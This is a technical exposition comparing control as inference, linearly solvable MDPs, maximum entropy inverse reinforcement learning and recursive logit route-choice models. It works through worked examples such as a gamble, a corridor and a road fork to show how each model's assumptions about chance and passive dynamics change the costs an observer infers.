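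Under exact conditioning, no reward for the bad outcome fits the data. When that reward is 0, the model predicts the safe action 27 per cent of the time. As the bad outcome gets worse, this rises towards 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.5), or 42 per cent, and no penalty can raise it further. A learning algorithm that may adjust the other rewards can fit the data by lowering the reward of the good outcome to about −4.2 or raising the safe reward to about 3.2. Either change wrongly implies that the demonstrator, who is only being cautious, would rather have the safe result than win.

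A similar error can occur with movements. Suppose someone's hand is a distance x from a target and she makes one correction u, after which random noise with variance 1 shifts the hand. The cost is u²/2 plus half the squared final distance. The correction that minimizes the average cost is −x/2. Under exact conditioning, a formula that Ito and Kashima derive for linear systems gives an average correction of −x/3, because the noise in the posterior also moves the hand by −x/3 on average. With a noise variance of 8, the average correction shrinks to −x/10. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) describes this weakening of feedback as a form of risk-seeking. If an observer assumes exact conditioning and keeps the same correction cost and a noise variance of 1, she cannot explain someone who corrects more than half the distance on average, whatever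 penalty she assumes for missing the target.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's solution lets inference change the policy but not the dynamics. *Variational inference* replaces a distribution with the closest member of a more convenient family. It is *structured* if the members of the family keep some of the dependencies in the original model. Here the family contains every trajectory distribution that an agent could produce by following any policy π under the true starting distribution and transition probabilities.

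To find the closest member, one minimises the KL divergence of π's trajectory distribution from the posterior. The transition probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel, so this amounts to maximising the expected reward minus the policy's KL divergence from the prior, as with deterministic dynamics in the previous section. With random dynamics, however, the best policy may not reach the objective's upper limit, log P(all O_t true). In the gamble, the limit is −0.83, but the best policy reaches −1.67. The divergence of 0.84 remains because no policy can change the odds of a fair coin.

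Maximising this objective backwards from the last step gives

Q_t(x,a) = r(x,a) + Σ p(x'|x,a) V_{t+1}(x'),

with the same soft maximum over actions as before. The agent still chooses randomly among its actions, but it averages over chance in the ordinary way, so it takes the gamble 1.8 per cent of the time.

Even with the dynamics fixed, the policy depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, show that the opposite direction to Levine's, the divergence of the posterior from π's distribution, still leads back to the policy of exact conditioning. In the gamble, a policy that takes the risky action half the time loses in a quarter of its trajectories, while the posterior gives losing a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Levine's divergence averages over the policy's trajectories, so it penalises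 these losses heavily. The opposite divergence averages over posterior trajectories, which almost never include a loss. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* connects this contrast to attitudes to risk across the whole Rényi family.

Levine admits that the repair is a little unsatisfying because it departs from the convenient framework of graphical models. This is a substantial concession, since exact inference gives the wrong policy. The approximation works better because its designer has added the knowledge that nobody can influence the coin.

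Ziebart and colleagues arrived at the same policy in 2010 while working on the inverse problem. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the entropy of the agent's choices plus the entropy of the chance events. Osa and colleagues call the latter "bonus entropy". Maximising the total favours policies that seek out unpredictable places. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) adds that the resulting distribution may not be the product of a policy and the true dynamics, in which case no demonstrator could produce it.

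*Causal entropy* is the average of −Σ log π(a_t|x_t). It measures only the randomness of the choices, each of which may depend on the past but not on the future. Ziebart and colleagues look for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those whose average feature counts match the observed ones. With a multiplier θ for each feature, the problem becomes maximising the average of θ·f plus the causal entropy. This is Levine's fixed-dynamics objective with rewards θ·f and a uniform prior. If the dynamics are deterministic, the method is identical to the 2008 version, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes.

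Even with the repaired model, an observer can infer only average values, because the demonstrator responds only to averages. In the gamble, outcomes of 0 and −10 lead to the same behaviour as outcomes of 5 and −15, or a certain −5. The observer found the value −9.8 only because he already knew the reward for winning. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the general result that two rewards that give the same policy in a random environment need to agree only on average over the next states, and only up to shaping.

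### Why LMDPs share the assumption

An LMDP controller chooses the probabilities of the next states directly. The model therefore has no way to distinguish a choice from a coin flip, and the controller may change either for the same KL cost. In the gamble, the passive dynamics lead to the safe result with probability 1/2, and to winning or losing with probability 1/4 each. Weighting these by exp(−cost) gives:

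| Result | Cost | Passive probability | Probability under optimal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 50% | 42.4% |
| Win | 0 | 25% | 57.6% |
| Lose | 10 | 25% | 0.003% |

The controller gambles 57.6 per cent of the time and also wins 57.6 per cent of the time, which is the right solution if it can bias the coin. In control as inference, the agent uses the same policy but cannot bias the coin, which causes its losses.

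Dvijotham and Todorov state the restriction in their overview. Noise and control must be interchangeable, so that anything the controller can do could also happen by chance, and vice versa. This is reasonable in some systems. They show that an LMDP is equivalent to a deterministic problem in which the controller chooses its actions at random and gets a bonus for entropy, so all the randomness is the controller's own, as in the corridor.

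It can also be reasonable for continuous motion if noise and control act through the same channels. Many small disturbances push a moving hand, and the person can respond to each before the next arrives, so steering changes the probability of where the hand ends up. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* restates the result that KL control is equivalent to ordinary risk-neutral control in this setting. With the single correction in the example above, by contrast, the noise comes after the person's last chance to respond, and with a coin toss no correction is possible.

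OptV makes the same assumption, but it leads to a different error from the one above. Suppose the cautious demonstrator makes the choice 1,000 times, with 982 safe results, nine wins and nine losses. Wins and losses are equally common, and equally likely under the passive dynamics, so OptV infers that they have the same value. It assigns each a cost that is log[(982/0.5) / (9/0.25)], or 4.0, higher than that of the safe result. If the safe result costs 1, OptV assigns a cost of 5 to both winning and losing, when the true costs are 0 and 10. The average is right, but OptV attributes the equal frequencies to the demonstrator's indifference between winning and losing, when they are due to the coin being fair.

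### Separate weights for choices and chance

Bhole and colleagues make the assumption about chance adjustable. In their general problem, the agent chooses a policy, and a second optimisation sets artificial transition probabilities. The objective includes two penalties, which are the KL divergence of the policy from a baseline policy, divided by λ_P, and the KL divergence of the artificial transitions from the true ones, divided by λ_S. A larger λ_S reduces the penalty for changing the transitions.

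Let C(x,a) be the expected cost from taking action a in state x onwards, and let p(a|x) be the baseline policy. The solution is

C(x,a) = ℓ(x,a) − (1/λ_S) log Σ p(x'|x,a) exp(−λ_S v(x'))

v(x) = −(1/λ_P) log Σ p(a|x) exp(−λ_P C(x,a)).

If λ_S is positive, the second optimisation minimises the cost, so the agent plans for good luck. If λ_S is negative, it maximises the cost, and the agent plans for bad luck. As λ_S approaches zero, the transitions stay at their true values and the first equation becomes an ordinary average. With λ_P = 1, the gamble comes out as follows:

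| λ_S | Cost assigned to the gamble | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9.31 | 0.02% |
| near 0 | 5.00 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 5.7% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 57.6% |

The last row is exact conditioning, where the two weights are equal. This is also the case in which the Bellman equation becomes linear. Substituting the first equation into the second raises the sum over next states to the power λ_P/λ_S, which disappears only if the weights are equal. With λ = λ_P = λ_S and z(x) = exp(−λv(x)), the result is

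z(x) = Σ p(a|x) exp(−λℓ(x,a)) Σ p(x'|x,a) z(x').

From this equation, Bhole and colleagues recover the path integral and the compositionality of LMDPs, even when actions have random results.

But λ_P must be positive, so equal weights make λ_S positive and the agent risk-seeking. Within this family, the equation can be linear for a risk-neutral agent only if the dynamics are deterministic. In that case λ_S has no effect, and the artificial transitions must match the true ones because any others would have an infinite KL divergence.

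Repeating the calculation makes the difference larger. Bhole and colleagues prove that if each solution becomes the baseline for the next round, the method with fixed dynamics never increases the ordinary expected cost. The method with equal weights instead never worsens the classical risk-seeking objective. In the gamble, the method with fixed dynamics soon picks the safe action almost every time, while the method with equal weights gambles 58 per cent of the time after one round, 65 per cent after two and 96 per cent after ten.

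### Risk-sensitive LMDPs

Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, had already found a family of linear problems with different attitudes to risk by replacing the KL control cost with a Rényi divergence and the expected total cost with a risk-sensitive one. A positive value of their parameter α means risk aversion and a negative value means risk-seeking, which is the opposite of the sign convention for λ_S. At α = 0 the problem is an ordinary LMDP, which they call risk-neutral. Here, "risk-neutral" refers to neutrality towards the chance that remains after the controller has changed the transition probabilities.

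The value function satisfies

v(x) = q(x) − (1/(1−α)) log Σ p(x'|x) exp(−(1−α)v(x')),

which is linear in exp(−(1−α)v). The optimal law has the same form for every α, with each passive probability weighted by exp(−v(x')).

Dvijotham and Todorov also interpret the problem as a game. For positive α, the controller proposes transition probabilities and an adversary replaces them with others, at a cost that falls as α grows. For negative α, the second player helps the controller. At α = 1, the adversary's best reply is to restore the passive dynamics exactly, and the value function is the expected state cost of the uncontrolled system.

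They tested the family on a point mass moving over two hills, where cost decreases with height. One hill is taller but so steep that a small disturbance can push the mass off it. The controller with α = −0.1 favored the tall hill, and the one with α = 0.1 kept the mass on the lower, broader hill. At α = 0, the mass divided its time almost equally between them. Small changes in α can thus change which option the controller favors when the two are nearly equal.

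This kind of risk aversion does not correct the assumption about chance. Ito and Kashima object that the controller still has full control over the transition probabilities, which real systems seldom allow. In the single gamble, for example, the results are terminal states with fixed costs, so v(x') does not depend on α, and the controller wins 57.6 per cent of the time however risk-averse it is.

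In their overview, Dvijotham and Todorov say that inverse methods extend to this family if the observer knows α. In the corridor with α = 1, v(A) and v(B) are the passive costs, 6 log 2 and 4 log 2. The controller moves from A to B with probability 4/5 and from B to G with probability 64/65, compared with 3/4 and 11/12 in the ordinary LMDP. OptV recovers both values correctly from these transitions because the optimal law has the same form. But an observer who assumes α = 0 computes a cost of log 2.5 (about 0.92) for A and log 8.125 (about 2.09) for B, when both are log 2 (about 0.69). This wrong model still predicts every transition probability exactly, so more data from the same corridor would not reveal the mistake.

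## Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning seen through the two models

Ziebart and colleagues based maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL) on a principle about what an observer may assume from average features alone. The principle is not about what the demonstrator is trying to achieve, so it does not determine what the fitted rewards mean or whether they would still predict her behaviour on a different map. Control as inference and LMDPs each supply a model of the demonstrator. The two are easiest to compare on a road map, where a driver always makes the turn she chooses and the problem with random transitions does not arise.

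### Learning from a record of successes

Levine describes inverse reinforcement learning as estimating the probability that O_t is true for each state and action. The data are trajectories in which O_t is always true, because the observer assumes every demonstration is a success.

Rewards can't be learned from such data by maximizing the probability of success given the actions. The data contain only successes, so the best fit is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every step succeeds. In the twenty traffic jams of the earlier example, the driver took the exit eighteen times and stayed twice. Let the two rewards be r(exit) and r(stay), neither above zero. Given her actions, the probability that all twenty steps succeed is exp(18 r(exit) + 2 r(stay)), which is largest when both rewards are zero. Any other record gives the same result.

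The observer has to maximise the probability of the trajectories given success instead. Levine's objective is the sum, over all observed steps, of the logarithm of P(action | state, all O_t true). With equal prior probabilities, maximising it gives the same difference of log 9 between the driver's two rewards as before. If random walkers vanish when O_t is false, half of all walkers take the exit but 90 per cent of the survivors took it, so the share of walkers who survive must be nine times as large at the exit as on the other route. Adding the same number to both rewards changes how many walkers survive but not the proportion of survivors who took the exit. The observer therefore cannot learn from the record how often steps succeed, but could do so if the record also included failures, labelled as such.

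For whole trajectories, Bayes' rule gives

P(ζ | all O_t true) = p(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / P(all O_t true),

where p(ζ) is the prior probability of trajectory ζ and the denominator is the sum of p(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all trajectories. If there are N trajectories and each has prior probability 1/N, this is exactly the MaxEnt formula, and the partition function Z(θ) is N times the probability of optimality. Dividing by it is what rules out the trivial answer. Higher rewards for everything the driver did also make other trajectories more likely to succeed, and the division cancels whatever they have in common.

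The gradient follows in two lines. The log-likelihood of one trajectory is θ·f(ζ) − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z(θ) is Σ f(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), which is the average of the features under the model. So, per demonstration,

gradient = observed average features − predicted average features.

In the jam, with both rewards at zero, the observed share of exits is 0.9 and the predicted share is 0.5, so the reward for the exit goes up. The two shares are equal when the likelihood is at its maximum.

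To compute the predicted averages without listing every route, Ziebart and colleagues sweep through the map twice. The backward pass starts with Z = 1 at the terminal states and repeatedly applies

Z(x) = exp(r(x)) × Σ Z(x'), summed over the available actions.

Each action's share of this sum is its probability. The forward pass starts from the driver's first state and uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's features by its expected visits and summing over the states gives the predicted averages. Both passes must run again after every change of θ.

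This takes a lot of computation in large problems, and in continuous spaces the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Levine and Koltun (2012) point out in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*. They approximate Z using only the trajectories near each demonstration, and treat the distribution of those trajectories as Gaussian. For a single action u with reward −θu²/2, the approximation is exact: Z is √(2π/θ), and the best-fitting θ is one divided by the average of u². A demonstrator whose actions scatter half as widely around the best action therefore seems to care four times as much about getting it right. The method can also use demonstrations from a driver who executes every turn perfectly but takes a poor route, because the approximation leaves out routes far from hers.

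Later methods for large problems avoid computing Z. Levine describes adversarial methods, related to GAIL, in which the classifier contains the reward function. Training raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of samples from the current policy. This update uses the gradient above, with samples in place of the exact prediction.

The inference account thus explains why the observer should fit the trajectories and not the successes, and it gives the normalising constant a meaning. But its assumption that all trajectories have the same prior probability remains unexamined.

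### The control problem behind MaxEnt IRL

Dvijotham and Todorov based their claim that MaxEnt IRL inverts an LMDP on a comparison of trajectory probabilities. In an LMDP, a trajectory ζ has probability p(ζ) exp(−total state cost) / z(x₀), where p(ζ) is its probability under the passive dynamics. In MaxEnt IRL, its probability is proportional to exp(−total cost). They argue that the two are identical when the passive dynamics are uniform, which would make MaxEnt IRL a special case of OptQ, the slower of their two algorithms.

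If this is right, it adds a good deal to the entropy argument. In that argument, the spread of the distribution over routes reflects the observer's uncertainty, whereas in an LMDP it reflects variation in the demonstrator's own behaviour, which arises because steering has a control cost. The demonstrator also has a value function, which an observer can fit from single transitions without complete trips.

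At each step, MaxEnt IRL weights each possible next state by an exponentiated value, as Dvijotham and Todorov's method does. Its backward pass gives a move from x to x' the probability Z(x') / Σ Z(y), summed over the possible next states y. Osa and colleagues contrast the two methods by saying that MaxEnt IRL prefers larger rewards exponentially, while Dvijotham and Todorov's method prefers larger values of the next state, but this difference disappears in the single-step form.

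The weak point is the word "uniform". The MaxEnt formula requires passive dynamics that give every *trajectory* the same probability, but uniform passive dynamics give equal probability only to every *next state*.

### One road on the left, four on the right

A small example shows the difference. A traveller starts at S and turns left to L or right to R. One road leads from L to the destination, and four lead there from R. All five routes have the same cost and number of steps.

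Under MaxEnt IRL, routes with equal cost are equally likely. Each has probability 1/5, so the traveller turns right 80 per cent of the time.

In the LMDP with uniform passive dynamics, the uncontrolled system goes left or right with probability 1/2 each, and from R it takes each road with probability 1/4. The left route therefore has passive probability 1/2 and each right-hand route has 1/8. Since all routes have the same cost, steering has no benefit, so the controller leaves these probabilities unchanged and the traveller turns right 50 per cent of the time.

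Control as inference gives the same 50 per cent if its prior is uniform over the actions in each state. To get 80 per cent, the imaginary walkers would have to draw a complete route from a list of five at the start, instead of choosing a turn at each junction. Levine drops the uniform prior, one divided by the number of actions, from his equations. This is harmless if every state offers the same number of actions and all trajectories have the same length, but in the fork example the number of actions differs between states.

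So the claim that MaxEnt IRL inverts an LMDP with uniform passive dynamics is not true as it stands. It can be repaired. Let k(x) be the number of states that can follow x, let q(x) be the LMDP's state cost and let c(x) be the cost in MaxEnt IRL. A visit to x multiplies the weight of a trajectory by exp(−q(x)) / k(x) in the LMDP and by exp(−c(x)) in MaxEnt IRL. These factors are equal if

c(x) = q(x) + log k(x).

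For a terminal state, which has no successors, the two costs are the same. With this correction, the backward pass and z iteration become the same calculation. The backward pass sums over next states while z iteration averages over them, and log k(x) accounts for the difference. The two models then have the same value function and policy, and differ only in the cost of each step.

### What the observer infers

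Suppose a demonstrator at the fork goes left and right equally often, and the observer knows that all costs other than those of L and R are equal. An observer who assumes the LMDP concludes that L and R have equal costs too.

An observer using MaxEnt IRL starts from equal costs and predicts that the demonstrator will choose R 80 per cent of the time, because four of the five routes go through R. The observer sees her choose R only 50 per cent of the time and so lowers its reward. The gradient becomes zero when the four routes through R, each with weight exp(−c(R)), have the same total weight as the one route through L, with weight exp(−c(L)). This requires c(R) − c(L) = log 4, or about 1.39. The demonstrator then appears to dislike R, although she may only have chosen at random between the two turns.

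Both observers reproduce her behaviour exactly, but their predictions differ when the map changes. If three of the four roads at R close, the MaxEnt observer counts one route of weight 1/4 on the right and one of weight 1 on the left, and so predicts that right turns will fall to 20 per cent. The LMDP observer again spreads the passive dynamics evenly over the remaining roads, and predicts that right turns will stay at 50 per cent.

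The correction matters even when every state has the same number of successors, as in the corridor's states A and B. With the LMDP's costs of log 2 in A and B, MaxEnt IRL has Z = 1 in every state, so it predicts a random walk with no bias toward the goal. To reproduce the LMDP's behaviour, it needs a cost of log 2 + log 2 = log 4 in each of A and B. An observer who applies MaxEnt IRL to the corridor data would therefore report costs twice as large as those that produced the behaviour. A constant extra cost per step has no effect only when all trajectories also have the same length. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that earlier MaxEnt algorithms supported only data sets with trajectories of equal length, although the 2008 derivation allows paths of different lengths.

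Dvijotham and Todorov's experiment could not easily have exposed the discrepancy, because they compared the methods by their policies and value functions, which the correction leaves unchanged. Their grid allowed diagonal moves, so an open square has eight neighbours and a corner square has three. If both have the same cost in the LMDP, the corner should have a lower cost in MaxEnt IRL, by log(8/3), or about 0.98. The practical part of their conclusion still holds. With one parameter per state, an observer who wants MaxEnt costs can run the faster OptV with uniform passive dynamics and then add log k(x) to each cost.

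This shortcut is not available when the cost must be a weighted sum of given features, unless log k(x) is one of them. Without the shortcut, the two models can fit different policies to the same data. One way to choose between them is to add log k(x) as a feature and estimate its weight w from the data. MaxEnt IRL corresponds to w = 0 and the uniform LMDP to w = 1. If all other costs are equal, the odds of turning right at the fork are 4 to the power 1 − w. Data from a single junction cannot distinguish the effect of w from a real dislike of R, but data from a map where similar roads lead to different numbers of continuations can.

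The Pittsburgh taxi data probably contain such variation. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the road network with over 300,000 segments and 900,000 transitions between them, or about three successors per segment. They fitted a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds per segment in addition to the costs of turns and road types, and they say it helps to penalise routes made up of many short roads. A fixed cost can absorb the average of log k(x), but not its differences between junctions. Some of the 1.4 seconds may therefore reflect the number of side roads rather than drivers' dislike of short segments.

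### Does the taxi evidence favour counting routes?

Ziebart and colleagues used a similar fork in 2008, with three routes of equal reward from A to B. MaxEnt IRL gives each route a probability of 1/3. They compared it with an action-based model from earlier work, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q*(x,a)), where Q* is the reward of taking the action and then acting optimally. That model gives 50 per cent to the route that branches off alone and 25 per cent to each of the two that separate later. The probabilities change for the return trip. They regard this as a defect, known as *label bias*, because a route competes only with the alternatives at each junction and not with routes that branched off earlier.

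On this example, an LMDP with uniform passive dynamics makes the same predictions as the model rejected in "Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning". The equivalence that Dvijotham and Todorov claimed therefore fails on the kind of example that paper used to show what distinguishes MaxEnt IRL.

The LMDP differs from the action-based model, however. Suppose only one of the four roads at R is as good as the road at L, and the other three are open but far worse.

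| Roads from R | MaxEnt IRL | LMDP, uniform passive dynamics | Action-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four good | 80% turn right | 50% | 50% |
| One good, three hopeless | 50% | 20% | 50% |

In MaxEnt IRL, a hopeless road adds nothing to the sum over routes, so removing it would change nothing. In the LMDP, a traveller at R would drift onto a hopeless road three times out of four without control, and avoiding this incurs a control cost of log 4. Good side roads make R more attractive in MaxEnt IRL, while bad ones make it less attractive in the LMDP. In the action-based model, only the best road affects how attractive R is.

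On held-out taxi trips, MaxEnt IRL had an average log probability of −6.85, compared with −7.91 for the action-based model, so it gave the typical trip nearly three times the probability. This is some evidence for comparing whole routes, at least for professional drivers in a city they know. But Ziebart and colleagues fitted MaxEnt IRL over only a class of reasonably good routes, which may account for part of the gap. They did not test a model with passive dynamics, so the taxi data can't be used to tell whether w is nearer to zero or one.

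The entropy principle does not settle this question either. Entropy depends on what one counts as a separate possibility, and a map that shows two lanes of a street as two roads has more routes than one that shows a single road. One can make this choice explicit by minimising the KL divergence from a reference distribution over routes while still matching the average features. The solution weights each route by its reference probability times exp(θ·f). The result is MaxEnt IRL if the reference treats all routes as equally likely, and the LMDP if the reference is a random walk on the map. The modeller has to choose the reference, because the average features contain no information about it.

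### The same equations in transport research

Transport researchers derived MaxEnt IRL's equations differently, and their derivation gives a reason for counting routes. To predict how traffic spreads over a network, they have long used *discrete choice models*, in which a traveller picks the option with the highest utility. Part of each utility is random to the observer. If the random parts of complete routes are independent and follow an extreme-value distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of the non-random part of its utility.

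The trouble is that a city has too many routes to list. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, trace the idea of avoiding the list to a traffic assignment method that Dial published in 1971. In 2013, Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom turned it into a model that one can estimate from observed trips, the *recursive logit*. The traveller chooses one link of the network at a time. As *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) sets it out, moving from x to x' has utility

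r(x'|x) + μ ε(x'),

where the first term depends on attributes such as travel time, ε is the random part and μ is its scale. The traveller picks the link with the highest sum of immediate utility and expected utility from there on. If the ε are independent extreme-value variables with mean zero, the expected utility V(x) of the best choice is a log-sum-exp:

V(x) = μ log Σ exp([r(x'|x) + V(x')] / μ).

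With Z(x) = exp(V(x)/μ), this becomes

Z(x) = Σ exp(r(x'|x)/μ) Z(x'), with Z = 1 at the destination.

This is a linear system of the same form as an LMDP's, except that the weights need not include passive probabilities. With μ = 1 and rewards that depend only on the current state, it is Ziebart's backward pass. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) describes it as a key difference that MaxEnt IRL uses value iteration while recursive logit solves linear equations. This difference is only in the solver, because repeating the backward pass converges to the solution of the linear system whenever the sum over routes converges.

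The behavioural interpretation is new, however. In the recursive logit model, the traveller always chooses the best option given what she sees, which includes things the observer cannot see, such as a delivery van blocking a lane. Zimmermann and Frejinger relate the model to a shortest-path problem in which the traveller learns the actual costs of the outgoing links only when she reaches a junction.

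This explains why she prefers R when all average costs are equal. At R she will be able to pick the best of four roads based on their current condition, while at L there is only one. With μ = 1, the expected value of the best of four independent extreme-value variables is log 4 higher than that of one. This difference is the value of having options, and it makes turning right 80 per cent of the time sensible. For such a traveller, an even split would be evidence that she dislikes R. The uniform LMDP subtracts this log 4, which suits a traveller who has no information to wait for and drifts unless she makes an effort.

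### When routes overlap

The value of options is log 4 only if the four roads vary independently. If they are short side streets at the end of a long common road, most problems that affect one route will affect all four, and a traveller may treat them as little more than one route. Recursive logit still counts them as four routes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review that connects route choice with inverse reinforcement learning, lists several remedies for such correlation.

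*Path-size corrections* reduce the weight of routes that share links. The usual form multiplies each route's weight by its size, which is calculated by dividing each link's share of the route's length by the number of routes that use the link, then adding up the results. Suppose each route at the fork has three links of equal length and the four right-hand routes share only the first. Each right-hand route then has a size of 1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 = 3/4. Their combined weight is 3, compared with 1 for the left route, so 75 per cent of travellers turn right. If the shared stretch makes up nine-tenths of the length, 57 per cent do.

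*Nested recursive logit* lets the scale of the random part differ between places. If the scale is 1 at S and μ at R, the value of the options at R is μ log 4, and the odds of turning right are 4 to the power μ. With μ = 1/2, the odds are two to one. As μ approaches zero, the traveller at R learns nothing useful that the observer doesn't know, and the probability of turning right approaches 50 per cent. μ has the same effect as 1 − w in the model with log k(x) as a feature, so a behavioural quantity can replace an arbitrary weight.

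A third approach, *perturbed utility route choice*, distributes a flow of travellers over the links instead of assigning probabilities to routes. The flow maximises total utility minus a convex penalty, which keeps everyone from crowding onto one route. Routes that share a link interact through the flow on that link. At the three-link fork, suppose the penalty is half the squared flow on each link. If a share s of the travellers goes right, the penalty is ¾s² on the right and 1½(1 − s)² on the left, and the best value of s is two-thirds.

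Tran and colleagues warn that these kinds of dependence are not interchangeable, and that a neural network may improve predictions without revealing which kind is present. The log 4 at the fork is similarly ambiguous. It can represent a dislike of R, a habit of choosing evenly between turns, or four roads that are really one. Observing what happens when roads close would help distinguish these explanations, but Tran and colleagues find that evidence from actual interventions, and from applying models to other networks, is still limited.

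## Passive dynamics as a model of the demonstrator

The two observers at the fork in the road inferred different costs from the same choices because they had different ideas of how the traveller would move if she had no reason to prefer any route. In an LMDP, the passive dynamics represent that idea. A robot's passive dynamics may simply be how it moves with its motors off, but for a person or an animal they are a theory of behaviour. Under this theory, some default way of behaving has no control cost, effort is the KL divergence from that default, and whatever never happens by default is impossible. The inverse algorithms also assume that the observer knows the default.

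### A default that costs nothing

A pendulum swings under gravity without being pushed, so it is easy to accept that its default motion has no control cost. Dvijotham and Todorov object to assuming uniform passive dynamics for physical systems because a good controller can often exploit what the system does by itself.

The drive home is harder to model. A car without a driver stays parked, so under physical passive dynamics the woman could never leave the office. An observer has to use some other default, such as a driver who turns at random or one who takes her usual route. Neither is physically free, because driving at random uses as much petrol as driving home. So for most human decisions, the observer has to choose the "cost-free" default, because he can't measure it by removing the control.

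### The price of an unlikely move

In an LMDP, the control cost of making a move certain is −log p, where p is the move's default probability. This cost is 0.69 if p is 1/2 and 4.6 if p is 0.01. Suppose two identical light switches take the same force to press, but by default the demonstrator would press one half the time and the other once in a hundred times. Making the second press certain has almost seven times the control cost of making the first certain. Lifting a suitcase and lifting a letter have the same control cost if they are equally likely by default.

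Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive the logarithm from three assumptions. The cost of bringing about an event depends only on its probability, rarer events cost more, and the cost of doing something in two stages is the sum of the two stages' costs. Forcing two successive moves of probability 1/2 must then cost the same as forcing one move of probability 1/4, and only a multiple of −log p satisfies all three assumptions. The derivation is sound, but someone who studies muscles would dispute the first assumption.

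Ortega and Braun also give a physical example, in which pushing a piston to confine a gas molecule to a fraction p of its box, at constant temperature, takes work proportional to −log p. They extend the formula to a coin, a door and a train, each of which starts in one of two positions at random and has to end up in a chosen one. The factor that converts −log p into work differs for each object, since turning a train round takes more work than turning over a coin. An LMDP uses the same factor in every state. Ortega and Braun's general theory allows a different factor at each decision, but it reduces to z iteration only when all the factors are equal.

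For continuous motion, the control cost is u²/(2σ²), so doubling the noise σ cuts the cost of the same control u to a quarter. The model therefore assigns lower control costs to a demonstrator with shakier hands, even though she would probably find control harder.

Rescaling removes part of the problem. Suppose two people have the same state cost Q and effort cost u²/2, but their noise levels σ are 1 and 2. Dividing each person's costs by σ² puts her problem into LMDP form without changing her best control. An inverse algorithm then recovers Q for the person with σ = 1 and Q/4 for the other. An observer who compares these estimates directly will wrongly conclude that the noisier person cares a quarter as much about her task. He first has to multiply each estimate by that person's σ², which requires measuring the noise separately.

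### Moves that never happen by default

Todorov counts the infinite cost of moves with zero default probability as an advantage because it rules out what is physically impossible, but it can also rule out things people do on purpose and would never do by accident. For someone at a telephone, dialling a particular ten-digit number has a cost of 10 log 10, or about 23, if the default is to press random keys, but is impossible if the default is to leave the telephone alone.

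The same difficulty arises when an observer estimates the passive dynamics from a sample. A move with probability 0.01 is missing from about 37 per cent of samples of 100 moves. If the observer sets its probability to zero and the demonstrator later makes that move, no cost function can explain the data. OptV may not reveal this, because it leaves out the term log p(x'|x), which would be minus infinity. In the corridor, a recorded jump from A straight to G would add one departure from A and one arrival in G, and the algorithm would still return a cost. The observer should therefore check every transition against the passive dynamics before fitting. Replacing zeros with small probabilities avoids the infinity, but the control cost of forcing the move is log 10, or about 2.3, higher with a probability of 0.001 than with 0.01.

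### One record, several sets of costs

In the corridor, the demonstrator moves forward with probability 3/4 from A and 11/12 from B. So far the passive probability of moving forward has been 1/2 in both states. Let it now be a in A and b in B. Comparing the observed odds with the default odds gives the desirabilities:

- from A, z(B)/z(A) = 3(1−a)/a
- from B, 1/z(A) = 11(1−b)/b

Putting these into the linear Bellman equation gives

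q(A) = log[4(1−a)] and q(B) = log[4a(1−b)/(1−a)].

| Default probability of moving forward | q(A) | q(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 in both states | log 3 | 0 |
| 1/2 in both states | log 2 | log 2 |
| 3/4 in both states | 0 | log 3 |
| 3/4 in A, 11/12 in B (her own habits) | 0 | 0 |

Every row reproduces her behaviour exactly. If the observer thinks the floor slopes back towards the start, A seems costly and B free. If he thinks it slopes the other way, B seems costly and A free. If he uses her own habits as the passive dynamics, she appears to have no reason to avoid either state. This last result holds in every LMDP, since a controller with no state costs and equal final costs leaves the passive dynamics unchanged.

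The uniqueness result for LMDPs therefore applies only once the passive dynamics are fixed. More data from the same corridor cannot show which row is right, but changing the task could. If all the costs were removed, an observer who used the second row would expect the demonstrator to move forward half the time, while one who used the last row would expect her to behave as before.

### Physics, habit, prior and limited thought

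Todorov himself interprets the passive dynamics as physical, which is useful because an engineer can often measure or simulate them without looking at the demonstrator's choices. However, an observer who uses physical dynamics as the default treats the demonstrator's habits as preferences. If she always turns left out of habit, the observer infers that she values what lies on the left.

If the default is a habit, the recovered cost has a different meaning. Suppose the demonstrator acquired her habit by behaving optimally under state costs q₂, and now behaves optimally under q₁ with the same passive dynamics. Her old law is proportional to p(x'|x)z₂(x') and her new one to p(x'|x)z₁(x'). With the old law as the default, the desirability that explains the new behaviour is z₁/z₂, and the linear Bellman equation gives a cost of

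log( G[z₁](x) / G[z₂](x) ) − log( z₁(x) / z₂(x) ) = q₁(x) − q₂(x).

The observer thus recovers how her costs have changed since she formed the habit. If a flood in the corridor raises the cost of B from log 2 to log 4, she moves from B to G with probability 23/24 instead of 11/12. With her old habits as the default, the algorithm gives a cost of zero for A and log 2 for B. These values correctly measure the change in her costs, but they omit the preferences she had before the flood.

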